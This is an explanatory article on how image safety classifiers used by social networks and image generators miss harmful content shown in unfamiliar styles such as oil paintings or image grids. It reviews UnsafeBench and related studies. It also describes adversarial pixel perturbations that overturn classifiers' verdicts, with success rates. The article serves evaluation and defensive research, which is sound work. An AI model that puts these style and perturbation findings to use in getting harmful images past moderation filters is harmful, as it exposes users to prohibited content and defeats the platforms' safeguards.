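# Robustness of Image Safety Classifiers to New Visual Styles of Harmful Content

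## What an image safety classifier is and where it is used

An image safety classifier is a model that takes an image, sometimes with a written policy, and returns a score or a verdict on whether the image is prohibited. Policies differ, but most cover sexual content, gore, hate symbols and self-harm. Social networks run these models on uploads, and companies that offer image generators run them on the generated images. A classifier that catches prohibited content in a photograph will often miss the same content in a painting, a cartoon or another style that was rare or absent in its training data.

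A safety policy may or may not treat a photograph of a man lying in the street with an open stab wound and an oil painting of the same scene alike. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of about 10,000 real and AI-generated images, describes whether unsafe content remains unsafe in an artistic rendering as an open question, and labels its own images by content and intention, regardless of form. The social network Bluesky does distinguish by form for adult material. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) lists "figurative" as a separate label among those the platform applies automatically, alongside "porn", "sexual" and "nudity". Policies can differ much more widely than this. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled one set of images under five written policies, and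 the share marked unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive to 59% under the strictest. A classifier that passes the painting therefore makes an error only if the policy prohibits the painting, and any miss rate for paintings presupposes such a policy.

### Three designs

The most direct way to build a classifier is to train a neural network from scratch on labelled images. The usual example is *NudeNet*, an open-source nudity filter from notAI.tech. Its classifier passes an image's pixels through Xception, a standard image-recognition network made of many layers of filters, and returns the probabilities that the image is "safe" or "unsafe". During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares these probabilities with each image's label and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error, so everything the network can recognise comes from the training images.

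Accounts of NudeNet's training data differ slightly. Qu and colleagues report that the classifier was trained on roughly 160,000 automatically labelled images, whereas notAI.tech gives that figure for its detector, a separate model that draws boxes around body parts. Qu and colleagues also list drawings and hentai among the categories in the classifier's training set, so it was not limited to photographs. The later package from notAI.tech centres on the detector, which returns a list of detections, so whoever deploys it must decide which detections should lead to an image being blocked.

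A classifier takes less compute to train if it reuses most of an existing network, such as CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts to place an image and a fitting caption close together in a shared numerical space. The developer of a classifier freezes CLIP's image encoder, so that its weights no longer change, and uses it to turn each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. A small scoring head then maps the embedding to a score. *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (Schuhmann, 2022) is a widely used head of this kind. It takes 768 numbers as input and outputs one value between 0 and 1, where 1 means "not safe for work".

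The head is small. In NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw*, a version of Schuhmann's model for cleaning datasets, the head takes 768 numbers as input and passes them through layers of 64, 512, 256 and 1, with about 214,000 weights in total. A sigmoid function then converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Because only the head is trained, a developer can train a classifier with few labelled images. Qu and colleagues describe a CLIP-based classifier with five heads that was trained on 800.

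Some filters have no trained head. The one that ships with the image generator Stable Diffusion compares an image's embedding with the text embeddings of 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude", and blocks the image if it is too close to any of them. All these variants work from the embedding rather than the pixels, so they can use only the information that CLIP's encoder has kept.

In the most recent design, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, applies a policy that the operator has written out. Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), a VLM with 4 billion parameters, works like this. The input is the image, followed by an instruction that contains the policy, for instance a sentence prohibiting depictions of explicit sexual acts, and the question whether the image violates it. The answer must start with "Yes" or "No". The system does not simply take the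 word that comes out. It takes the likelihood that the model assigns to each of the two words and computes

score = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

where LL is the log-likelihood of the word, and T and α are settings that control how far the score may stray from 0.5. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words. With T = 1 and α = 0 the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Raising α to 0.1 pulls it down to 0.70.

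General-purpose VLMs can do the same job, but their output is less structured. Qu and colleagues needed a second language model to sort the VLMs' free-text answers into safe, unsafe and uncertain, and they counted a refusal to answer as "unsafe".

A written policy is useful because an operator can change it without retraining the model, but the model may not follow the new text. Majumdar and colleagues gave several VLMs Bluesky's policy at different levels of detail and found that the detailed rules roughly halved the number of flagged posts and raised F1, a combined accuracy measure explained below, by up to 25%. But Llama Guard 4, a VLM that Meta had fine-tuned on a fixed list of harms, did worse with Bluesky's full policy (an F1 of 0.24) than the general model it derives from (0.44). Piao and colleagues found that image guardrails trained under a single policy also adapted poorly to new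 policies.

Smaller designs remain in use because they need less computation. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, the open-weight model Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute when given the complete policy. At that rate, the same set-up would take nearly four years to process a hundred million posts.

### From score to verdict, and how to count the errors

Someone picks a threshold, and the system blocks any image that the classifier scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful images but also blocks more permitted ones.

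The table shows the errors at one fixed threshold. The counts are illustrative but realistic. Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts by hand and found 2.7% of them unsafe, and the other counts reproduce the precision and recall they report for Google's Gemini 3.5.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Permitted | 15 | 958 | 973 |

The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of harmful images that pass, here 9 of 27, or 33%. Recall is one minus the miss rate, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted images that the system blocks, 15 of 973, or 1.5%. Precision is the share of blocked images that are harmful, 18 of 33, or 55%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.60. Accuracy is close to useless on data like these, because the classifier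 in the table gets 97.6% of verdicts right and one that never blocked anything would get 97.3%.

F1 scores from different test sets should be compared with care, because precision depends on how common harmful content is. If the same classifier, with the same miss rate and false positive rate, is run on a test set that is half harmful, its precision rises from 55% to about 98% and its F1 from 0.60 to about 0.79. F1 can also hide the balance between precision and recall. Bluesky's deployed system had an F1 of 0.22 on the random posts, with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12, so it flagged no harmless posts but missed nearly nine in ten harmful ones.

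AUC, the area under the curve, measures a classifier's performance without depending on a single threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly drawn harmful image scores higher than a randomly drawn permitted one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. A related metric, PR-AUC, is the area under a plot of precision against recall. Both measure how well a classifier ranks images, which can mislead when styles differ. If every painting scored 0.3 lower than the matching photograph, the AUC measured on paintings alone would not change, but a threshold set on photographs would let many harmful paintings through. For a deployed filter, the miss rate at the threshold in use is more informative.

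### Why a list of known images is not enough

Platforms also use hash matching, a much simpler tool that does not assess what an image shows. Software computes a short fingerprint of the image, called a hash, and looks it up in a database of hashes of prohibited images that people have already reviewed. With perceptual hashes, copies still match after being resized or recompressed. The method is fast and its matches are rarely wrong, but it can only find images that are already in the database.

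The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes how the charity used image matching and manual review to check the NudeNet dataset, which contains more than 700,000 images. The charity identified nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful material of minors, and sent a removal notice to the site that distributed the dataset. It did not search for abuse material that it did not already know. A newly generated image has no entry in any database of known material, whatever its content or style, so a platform needs a classifier or a human reviewer to assess it.

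### Where classifiers sit

A classifier can first be applied to an image generator's training data, before the generator is trained. OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. Its staff started with a few hundred positive and negative examples per category, then had people label more images that were difficult for the classifiers. They set the threshold to favour recall over precision because they reasoned that training a model on more data later is much easier than making it forget something. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

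Those false positives were unevenly distributed. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, while "man" became only 6% less frequent, and OpenAI had to reweight the remaining data to correct the imbalance. Smaller developers can do the same kind of filtering with ready-made tools such as NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier*, which is part of the company's data-curation software and uses Schuhmann's CLIP-based model.

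False positives matter more when a classifier screens uploads, because each one takes down somebody's post. OpenAI offers other companies a classifier for this purpose, introduced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). It checks images for violence, self-harm and sexual content. Its scores are calibrated, so roughly 80% of the items that score 0.8 for a category should violate the policy, which makes it easier to choose a threshold. Bluesky relies on an outside vendor, Hive, for its six automated labels and on human moderators for rudeness, intolerance and threats.

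A commercial image generator can have checks at several more points. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a current example. OpenAI uses safety classifiers on the training data. When a user sends a request, a language model checks it against policy before it reaches the image generator. A "safety reasoning model", a multimodal model that OpenAI trained to reason about a prompt's intent and about content policies, then examines the text together with any image the user has supplied, because a harmless photograph and a harmless-sounding instruction can combine to produce a malicious edit. If neither check stops the request, the generator makes the image, and the same safety model examines it before the user sees it. In OpenAI's own test with prompts written to provoke violations, around 1% still produced a violating image that this system would have shown.

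OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), on the previous version, shows more clearly how much each layer contributes. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from adversarial prompts, and an automated grader marked 685 of them as violations. The image check alone caught 87.3% of those, the prompt check alone 77.2%, and the two together 96.1%. If the two checks failed independently, they would both miss about 2.9% of the violations. They actually missed 3.9%, so some images are hard for both. These recall figures are measured against another AI model's judgement (a consensus of ten judgements per image), so they exclude any violation the grader missed.

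Visual style affects these layers differently. If someone requests an oil painting of a stabbing, the prompt check can detect the stabbing from the text, but the check on the finished image has to recognise it in a painted style. An image uploaded to a social network may have no prompt or caption, so the image classifier has to work without the help of a text check.

### Style variants, perturbations and changes of content

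A style variant is an image that depicts the same harmful content as another image in a different style, as the painted stabbing does. Anyone who looks at the two images can see the difference. People can make style variants without intending to deceive, for example because they like oil paintings.

Most research on fooling classifiers has studied adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the pixels, usually invisible, computed to make a particular classifier err. Formally, an adversarial perturbation is the change Δx that maximises the classifier's loss L(θ, x + Δx, y), where θ is the classifier's weights, x is the image and y is its correct label, while no pixel value changes by more than a limit ε. Qu and colleagues set ε at 0.01, about 1% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise of that size left at least 99.9% of the correct verdicts of five conventional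 classifiers unchanged, while an optimised perturbation of the same size, found with the strongest of their three methods, left at most 0.3% unchanged. The optimisation therefore caused the errors, and in these tests it required access to the classifier's internals. Presenting harmful content as a painting requires no such access and changes pixels by far more than any such limit allows, so a classifier could withstand every perturbation within the limit and still miss the painting.

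Piao and colleagues used an image editor to make unsafe pictures safe with the smallest possible change, for example by replacing a weapon with a camera. The scene and style stay the same, but the correct verdict changes because the harmful content is gone. Style variants are the opposite case, since nearly everything about how the picture looks changes while the correct verdict stays the same, as long as the policy covers both forms.

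Style and content are hard to separate in practice, because restyling an image can also change what it shows. Qu and colleagues had an image generator make oil-painting and grid-layout versions of 40 unsafe photographs. They then checked the results by hand for altered content and kept only 17 of the 40 originals in the test. Without that check, some of the apparent misses in their results could have been correct verdicts on images that no longer showed any harm.

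## How much detection falls when the style changes

UnsafeBench reports two relevant experiments. In the larger one, Qu and colleagues ran eight classifiers on about 10,000 images, roughly half from the web and half AI-generated, but images from these two sources differ in much more than style. In the smaller one, they tested style more directly by turning photographs into oil paintings and running three of the classifiers on the results, but they used only 17 photographs.

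### The images and their labels

The web images come from LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The generated images come from Lexica, an online gallery of images, most of them made with Stable Diffusion. Qu and colleagues searched both with 158 keywords for 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. The policy's definitions are broad enough that a picture of a ballot box or a vaccination can count as "unsafe".

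The search returned 12,932 images. Two authors labelled each one as safe, unsafe or not applicable, and a third resolved disagreements. They dropped the 2,786 images labelled not applicable, such as those too blurry to judge, which left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe. This removed 29% of the generated images and 13% of the web images, so the benchmark leaves out many of the generated images that people found hardest to interpret.

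Qu and colleagues reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 (moderate agreement) between annotators in their preprint, but 0.697 (substantial agreement) in the published version. Kappa is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The published version also gives a raw agreement of 78%. Annotators assigning labels at random in the proportions above would have agreed about 37% of the time. Together, these percentages imply a kappa near 0.65, so the later figure looks more plausible. Even so, the labels are uncertain enough that a difference of one or two hundredths of F1 between classifiers means little.

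### Web images against generated images

Qu and colleagues call five of the eight classifiers conventional: Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, Schuhmann's CLIP-based detector, NudeNet, Q16 and MultiHeaded. Q16 compares an image's CLIP embedding with two learned text embeddings, one for morally positive images and one for morally negative ones, which its developers fitted to 2,941 real-world images with moral ratings. MultiHeaded is the five-headed classifier trained on 800 AI-generated images. The other three classifiers are general-purpose VLMs: the open models LLaVA and InstructBLIP, and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Qu and colleagues gave each VLM three differently worded instructions and took the majority verdict.

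The table shows F1 for sexual content, which every classifier except Q16 covers. The last row is calculated from the number of safe and unsafe images in the category.

| Classifier | Web images | Generated images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.833 | 0.727 | −0.106 |
| Schuhmann's detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | −0.105 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | −0.054 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | −0.039 |
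| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | −0.039 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | +0.123 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | +0.192 |
| Blocking every image | 0.82 | 0.76 | −0.06 |

The last row is included because F1 depends on the share of unsafe images, which differs between the two sets. In the sexual category, 352 of 510 web images are unsafe (69%), compared with 331 of 544 generated images (61%). A filter that blocked everything would therefore have an F1 score 0.06 lower on the generated images than on the web images, but it would still score far higher than NudeNet on both sets.

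This difference in the mix may explain some of the drop in the first three rows. If a classifier has the same miss rate and false positive rate on both sets, and does no worse than guessing, the change in the mix could lower F1 by at most 0.06 for Stable Diffusion's filter and Schuhmann's detector, and by at most 0.04 for NudeNet. So about half of the drop for the first two must have another cause. For NudeNet, the unexplained part could be under 0.02. MultiHeaded and LLaVA improved even though the change in the mix would tend to lower their F1.

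The same problem affects the other categories. In eight of the nine categories Q16 covers, its F1 moved in the same direction as the share of unsafe images. For shocking content, its F1 rose from 0.630 on web images to 0.836 on generated ones. This doesn't show that Q16 detects shocking content better in generated images, because the unsafe share also rose, from 27% to 72%, and a filter that blocked every image in the generated set would score 0.835.

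Violence is the exception, and its results are better evidence of a real loss in detection. The generated set has a slightly larger share of unsafe images in this category, which should raise F1, but Q16's F1 fell from 0.693 to 0.612 and GPT-4V's fell from 0.774 to 0.712. The other three classifiers that cover violence improved.

Qu and colleagues attribute the differences largely to training data. Schuhmann's detector and NudeNet were trained on web images and do worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded was trained on generated images and does better on them. MultiHeaded's developers also used Stable Diffusion, which made most of the Lexica images, so part of its advantage may come from familiarity with one generator. Such training cannot explain why LLaVA gained the most, because it was not trained to find unsafe generated images. The results show that generated images are not harder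 for classifiers in general. GPT-4V's F1 over all categories was almost the same on both sets, 0.712 and 0.707. Its overall F1 varied far more with the wording of the instruction, from 0.61 for the barest version to 0.71 for the most explicit.

### From generated images to artistic ones

A detection gap between generated images and LAION-5B images is only indirect evidence about style. Generated images can look like photographs, and LAION-5B contains many drawings and paintings. Qu and colleagues also measured more noise and visual complexity in the generated images, differences that have little to do with artistic style.

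To find out what caused the errors, they grouped the misclassified images by their CLIP embeddings and looked at the image nearest the centre of each group. For sexual content, they did this with the errors of Stable Diffusion's filter, Schuhmann's detector and NudeNet. The generated images that these classifiers wrongly passed formed four groups, two centred on nudity in an artistic style and two on grids of several small pictures. The classifiers rarely missed realistic nudity in the web images.

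This is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but it cannot give a miss rate for artistic images because it doesn't count the ones the classifiers caught.

The published version of UnsafeBench adds commercial filters and five more datasets, and the gaps look much larger. Google's SafeSearch had an F1 score of 0.72 on real-world images and 0.54 on generated ones, and Microsoft's filter had 0.78 and 0.48. The real-world and generated scores are hard to compare because three of the added real-world datasets, as the preprint describes them, contain only unsafe images. A classifier cannot produce a false positive on those datasets, which raises its F1.

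One of those datasets provides a counterexample. It contains 1,800 images from two classes of NudeNet's training data, "porn" and "hentai" (drawn pornography). SafeSearch scored 0.997 on it, which corresponds to a recall of about 99.4% if every image in the sample is unsafe. The proportion of drawings is not given, but unless it was tiny, SafeSearch must have caught nearly all of them. A drawn style is evidently not enough to make a filter miss sexual content, at least when the style is as common online as this one.

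### The same photographs, repainted

The smaller experiment tests the hypothesis about artistic style directly. Qu and colleagues picked 20 realistic sexual images and 20 realistic violent ones from LAION-5B. They chose only sexual images that Schuhmann's detector and NudeNet had already classified correctly, and only violent images that Q16 had. They used Stable Diffusion's image-editing function to make six oil-painting versions of each image, at strengths from 0.1 to 0.6, where a higher strength lets the generator depart further from the original. They also made three grid versions of each image, with four, nine and sixteen tiles.

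That gave 360 variants. After checking by hand which ones still showed the original content, they kept 17 photographs with nine variants each, 153 in total. By this count, 102 of the variants are paintings and 51 are grids. The share of correct verdicts generally fell as the painting effect got stronger and as the number of tiles grew.

This isolates style much better than comparing LAION-5B with Lexica does, because each painting is paired with a photograph of the same scene and someone has checked that the harm is still there. All the images are unsafe, so the share of correct verdicts is recall, and the mix of safe and unsafe images no longer matters. The gradual decline also suggests that the errors don't just come from a few odd pictures, since there would then be little reason for them to increase with strength.

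But the design has some problems. The classifiers had judged every original correctly, so their accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. Some of those photographs were probably borderline cases that almost any change would have pushed over the threshold. The painted versions had also passed through Stable Diffusion, which alters fine detail and leaves its own traces in any style. It would have helped to run the same photographs through the same generator at the same strengths, but keep them photographic, as a control. If the classifiers had missed those too, the cause would be the generator and not the oil paint style.

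It is also unclear whether the style was new to all three classifiers. Qu and colleagues describe them as trained only on real-world images, but NudeNet's training set includes drawings and hentai, though perhaps not oil paintings.

The sample of 17 photographs is also very small. If a classifier missed 5 of 17 paintings at some strength, or 29%, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate would run from about 10% to 56%. If the 17 were split evenly between sexual and violent images, each classifier would have only eight or nine from its own category, and 3 misses out of 9 would be compatible with a miss rate anywhere from 7% to 70%. Counting all 102 paintings does not solve this, because six versions of one photograph tend to be caught or missed together. The experiment provides decent evidence that repainting lowers detection for these three classifiers. It is too small to show whether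 10% of oil paintings would get through or half of them, and it provides no evidence about cartoons, engravings or any other style.

### Small pixel changes are a separate weakness

Qu and colleagues also tested adversarial perturbations on both sets of images. One method defeated the five conventional classifiers almost completely on both sets. Under a weaker, one-step method, Stable Diffusion's filter kept 60% of its correct classifications on web images but 35% on generated ones, and Q16 kept 50% and 31%.

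The likely reason is that the classifiers were already less confident about generated images, so a smaller change was enough to move a score across the threshold. An unfamiliar style may have a similar effect if it lowers the scores of harmful images without always changing the verdict. An ordinary test would count those images as correctly classified, but they would be the easiest to push below the threshold.

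VLMs held up better on average. Under the method that had overturned nearly all of the conventional classifiers' correct verdicts, LLaVA kept 71% of its correct verdicts on web images and 59% on generated ones, while InstructBLIP kept 47% and 57%. Another of the three methods reduced these figures further, to 46% and 47% for LLaVA and 16% and 32% for InstructBLIP. The test may explain part of the VLMs' advantage, because the researchers had to steer a VLM towards one particular answer within 100 steps, which is harder than changing a single score. They could not run the test on GPT-4V because it requires the model's gradients, which OpenAI does not release.

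Perturbations remain a problem for systems based on CLIP. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports on a filter that judges an image by finding similar images in a reference set. When the filter used the original CLIP, its accuracy on perturbed images fell below 6%. This figure does not measure how well the filter handles new styles.

### What newer classifiers show

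The models in UnsafeBench are old. GPT-4V, InstructBLIP and the tested version of LLaVA all date from 2023, and most of the conventional classifiers are older. But NVIDIA's data-curation tools still use one of them, Schuhmann's detector, so its weaknesses can affect which images end up in a new generator's training data.

Newer classifiers are better on generated images overall. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with the safe or unsafe labels that two people gave to 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's filter matched the human labels on 59.0% of the images, MultiHeaded on 73.5%, and the more recent Moderation API on 89.2%. Stable Diffusion's filter covers a narrower range of harms than the other two, which probably explains some of the gap.

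An 11% disagreement rate still allows large gaps for particular kinds of image. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, generated 36,000 images and found that classifiers including GPT-4o and Gemini misjudged between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content. They varied the context of the harmful content, not its style, so their result shows that current VLMs can fail when harmless parts of a picture change, but it doesn't estimate how often they fail on paintings. *SafeVision* (2025), which presents a newer image guardrail, describes the traditional test sets for such systems as close to saturated. There could still be a serious style gap, because a test set with few paintings can produce a high average even if classifiers do badly on them.

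Miss rates from different studies are also hard to combine because classifiers differ in what they flag as unsafe. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), four safety classifiers were run on the same generated images. They flagged between 9.2% and 19.3% of one set as unsafe, although all four ranked the main sets in the same order. When one classifier is used to grade another, the choice of grader could therefore halve or double the apparent amount of missed harm. A style test also needs human labels because the grader may fail on the same styles as the classifier being tested.

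Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, tested three NSFW classifiers on artistic nudity and found that their performance depended on artistic style as well as gender. The study is about the censorship of art, so it treats blocking a painting as the worse error, whereas the main concern in UnsafeBench is missing a harmful one.

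### Leaving whole styles out of training

Oil paintings might be harder than photographs for any classifier to judge, because brushwork hides detail, or they might be harder only for a classifier that has not seen oil paintings in its safety training. UnsafeBench cannot distinguish these two causes, because Qu and colleagues did not train any classifier both with and without a given style.

The way to do it is to train the same classifier twice for each style. One version learns from all the styles, and the other learns from all of them except, say, oil painting. To keep the comparison fair, the second version gets extra images in the remaining styles, so that both see the same number of images and the same range of harms. Both versions are then run on oil paintings that neither has seen. Writing m for the miss rate on a style s,

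difficulty of the style = m(s, trained with s) − m(photographs, trained with s)

cost of not having seen it = m(s, trained without s) − m(s, trained with s)

As a hypothetical example, suppose the full version misses 8% of harmful photographs and 14% of harmful oil paintings, and the version trained without oil paintings misses 31% of the paintings. Of the 23-point gap between 8% and 31%, 6 points come from the difficulty of the style and 17 from the missing training data. An operator could expect to remove the 17 points by adding oil paintings to the training set, but would need a better classifier to remove the other 6.

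The content has to match across styles, because who appears in an image can also affect a classifier's scores. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran Schuhmann's detector, Stable Diffusion's filter and an older network on harmless images. On one set, Schuhmann's detector wrongly flagged 18.5% of the images of women and 0.7% of those of men. It flagged 1 of 11,685 images without people. If the paintings in a style test showed more women than the photographs did, the classifier's scores would shift even if style had no effect. The audit did not compare styles, and it did not measure miss rates because the researchers lacked reliable sets of unsafe images and had ethical concerns about collecting them.

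For the style test, each scene should appear in every style, and people who do not know the classifier's verdict should check that the harm is still visible in each version. The test also needs matched permitted scenes, because a classifier that blocked every oil painting would miss no harmful ones, and only its false positive rate would reveal the problem. Testers should set the threshold once, on the styles used in training, since an operator cannot tune it for a style that has not appeared yet.

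Detection also depends on the rule that turns scores into verdicts. The older network in Leu and colleagues' audit has separate outputs for "porn", "hentai" and "drawings", but they flagged an image only if its "porn" score exceeded 0.7. Under that rule, drawn pornography that the network correctly identifies as hentai passes as safe, and retraining the network on more drawings would not fix this.

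"Unseen" can only mean unseen in safety training, because CLIP and the VLMs were trained on enormous collections of web images that include paintings, and removing those would require retraining the whole model. Outside researchers cannot withhold anything from the training of a closed model like GPT-4o. They can still compare its results on matched photographs and paintings, which shows the total gap but not its cause. Researchers should also withhold similar styles together, since a classifier trained on watercolours may do well on gouache too.

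The images should come from several generators, and some from human artists, so that traces left by a generator are not mistaken for effects of style. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) shows why, using a task unrelated to harm: distinguishing AI-made art from human art. It tested detectors trained on the output of earlier generators on images from a newer one, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, in ten art styles. Images in the style of ukiyo-e, the Japanese woodblock prints, remained comparatively easy to classify, and those in the style of Realism were the hardest. The styles were not new, but difficulty still varied among them, and a single average would hide that variation.

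A test like this needs far more than 17 scenes. To measure a miss rate of around 30% to within 5 points either way, researchers need about 320 harmful scenes per style. Using the same scenes in each style helps with the comparison, because only scenes where the two verdicts differ affect the result. Suppose that, out of 400 scenes, the classifier catches the photograph but misses the painting in 60, and does the reverse in 12. The miss rate is then 12 points higher for paintings, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 16 points. In the repainting experiment, the reverse could not happen, because Qu and colleagues had kept only photographs that the classifiers caught. For ten styles, with 400 harmful and 400 permitted scenes in each, people would have to check 8,000 images.

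## Why classifiers learn style along with harm

Training gives weight to any feature that reduces a classifier's errors on the training images, even if the feature has nothing to do with harm. If most of the harmful training images are photographs, the grain and lighting of a photograph can become part of what the classifier detects. Such a feature, called a shortcut, predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes an image harmful. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. Ordinary testing rarely reveals a shortcut because the test images usually come from the same sources as the training images, so the shortcut works on them too.

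### A classifier with two features

A toy classifier shows how this happens. Feature h is 1 if the image contains a cue for harmful content, such as an open wound, and 0 if it doesn't. Feature p is 1 if the image has the texture of a photograph and 0 if it looks painted. The classifier computes

z = 2h + 1.5p − 2.5

and turns z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A harmful photograph gets z = 2 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1 and a score of 0.73. The same scene in oil paint loses the 1.5 for texture, so z is −0.5 and the score is 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the painting passes.

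Correct training can produce these weights. Logistic regression, the standard way to fit such a classifier, would produce exactly these weights if 50% of the training photographs and 18% of the paintings were harmful, and if the wound cue appeared in 73% of harmful images and 27% of permitted ones in both styles. Because the cue is unreliable, knowing the style improves the prediction. In this training set, the odds of being harmful are 4.5 times as high for a photograph as for a painting, and the weight on photographic texture is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 1.5. A developer could easily end up with such a set by taking harmful images from sites that host mostly photographs and permitted ones from the web at large, which is full of drawings and logos.

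Weights of 3 for content and 0 for texture, with a bias of −1.5, would give the harmful scene a score of 0.82 in both styles. To reduce the texture weight to 0, the developer needs the same share of harmful images among paintings as among photographs, so that style no longer helps predict the label. That change alone would produce a content weight of 2, a texture weight of 0 and a bias of −1, which give both versions a score of 0.73. A content weight of 3 also requires a better content cue, one that appears in 82% of harmful images and 18% of permitted ones. A real network learns its cues as well as its weights, and it is probably more likely to learn a better content cue when style does not help predict the label.

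Now suppose the developer notices that the classifier misses harmful paintings and adds thousands of them to the original photographs, but adds no permitted paintings. Every painting in the training set is then harmful, so training can keep reducing the error by raising the score of anything painted. Partway through training, the weights might be 2 for content and −3 for photographic texture, with a bias of 2. The table shows the scores for all three sets of weights.

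| Image | Texture counts towards harm (2, 1.5, −2.5) | Style ignored (3, 0, −1.5) | Only harmful paintings added (2, −3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful photograph | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Harmful painting | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Permitted photograph | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Permitted painting | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.88 |

The classifier in the last column looks excellent on a test set of harmful paintings, but it also blocks every permitted painting because it has learned to treat any painting as harmful. If the added paintings all came from one image generator, it could learn that generator's traces instead. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, found shortcuts of this general kind in detectors of AI-made images, which often do badly on generators they were not trained on.

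Something similar happens in full-sized networks. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models from scratch on controlled mixtures of photographs and other styles, then tested whether they could name the objects in sketches. Models trained on photographs and four other styles, but no sketches, were right on 30.1% of the test sketches. When the training data also included sketches of other objects that were possible answers, accuracy fell slightly, to 28.1%. The researchers suspected that the models had learned to assign any sketch to one of the objects they had seen sketched. When they replaced the added sketches with sketches of objects that were not possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. A classifier that has seen paintings only as examples of harmful content is in the same position, and could learn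 to label any painting harmful.

If the training set contains no paintings, every image has photographic texture, so only the sum of the texture weight and the bias affects the fit. A texture weight of 1.5 with a bias of −2.5 fits such data exactly as well as a weight of 0 with a bias of −1, so the data don't determine how the classifier will score a painting. A harmful painting may also pass because the cue for harm itself depends on photographic texture. If the network recognises a wound partly by the wet gloss of blood in a photograph, the cue might be 0.3 instead of 1 for a painted wound. Even with no weight on texture, a harm weight of 2 and a bias of −1 would then give the painting a score of 0.40, and it would pass.

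### Texture and shape

The evidence that networks rely on texture comes from object recognition, and the best-known experiment is from 2018. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images in which shape and texture pointed to different objects, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed them to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled images, nearly all photographs. The usual measure, which *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) also uses, is

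shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

where N(shape) counts the answers that match the shape and N(texture) those that match the texture. Any other answer drops out. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, and ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, had 22.1%.

A network can do well on photographs using texture alone. In the same study, a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the shape of most objects, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet test images. If texture is enough to classify most of the training images correctly, training does little to make a network learn shape.

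The researchers then replaced the texture of every ImageNet picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the object. A ResNet-50 trained on the ordinary images had the right label in its top five for 92.9% of ordinary test images but 16.4% of repainted ones. The same architecture trained on the repainted images reached 79.0% on repainted images and 82.6% on ordinary ones, which it had never seen, and its shape bias was 81%. So the preference for texture came largely from the training data rather than the network's design, and what the network learned from repainted images carried over to ordinary ones much better than the reverse. Training on both sets together lowered accuracy on ordinary images only slightly, to 92.1%.

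The shape-bias score is a poor guide to how well a network perceives shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background of the test images raises a network's score, even though the network and the object's shape are unchanged. A network can therefore score higher because texture affects it less, without being any better at recognising shapes. A high score would be mildly encouraging for a safety classifier, but it would not establish that the classifier can recognise a stabbing in a painting.

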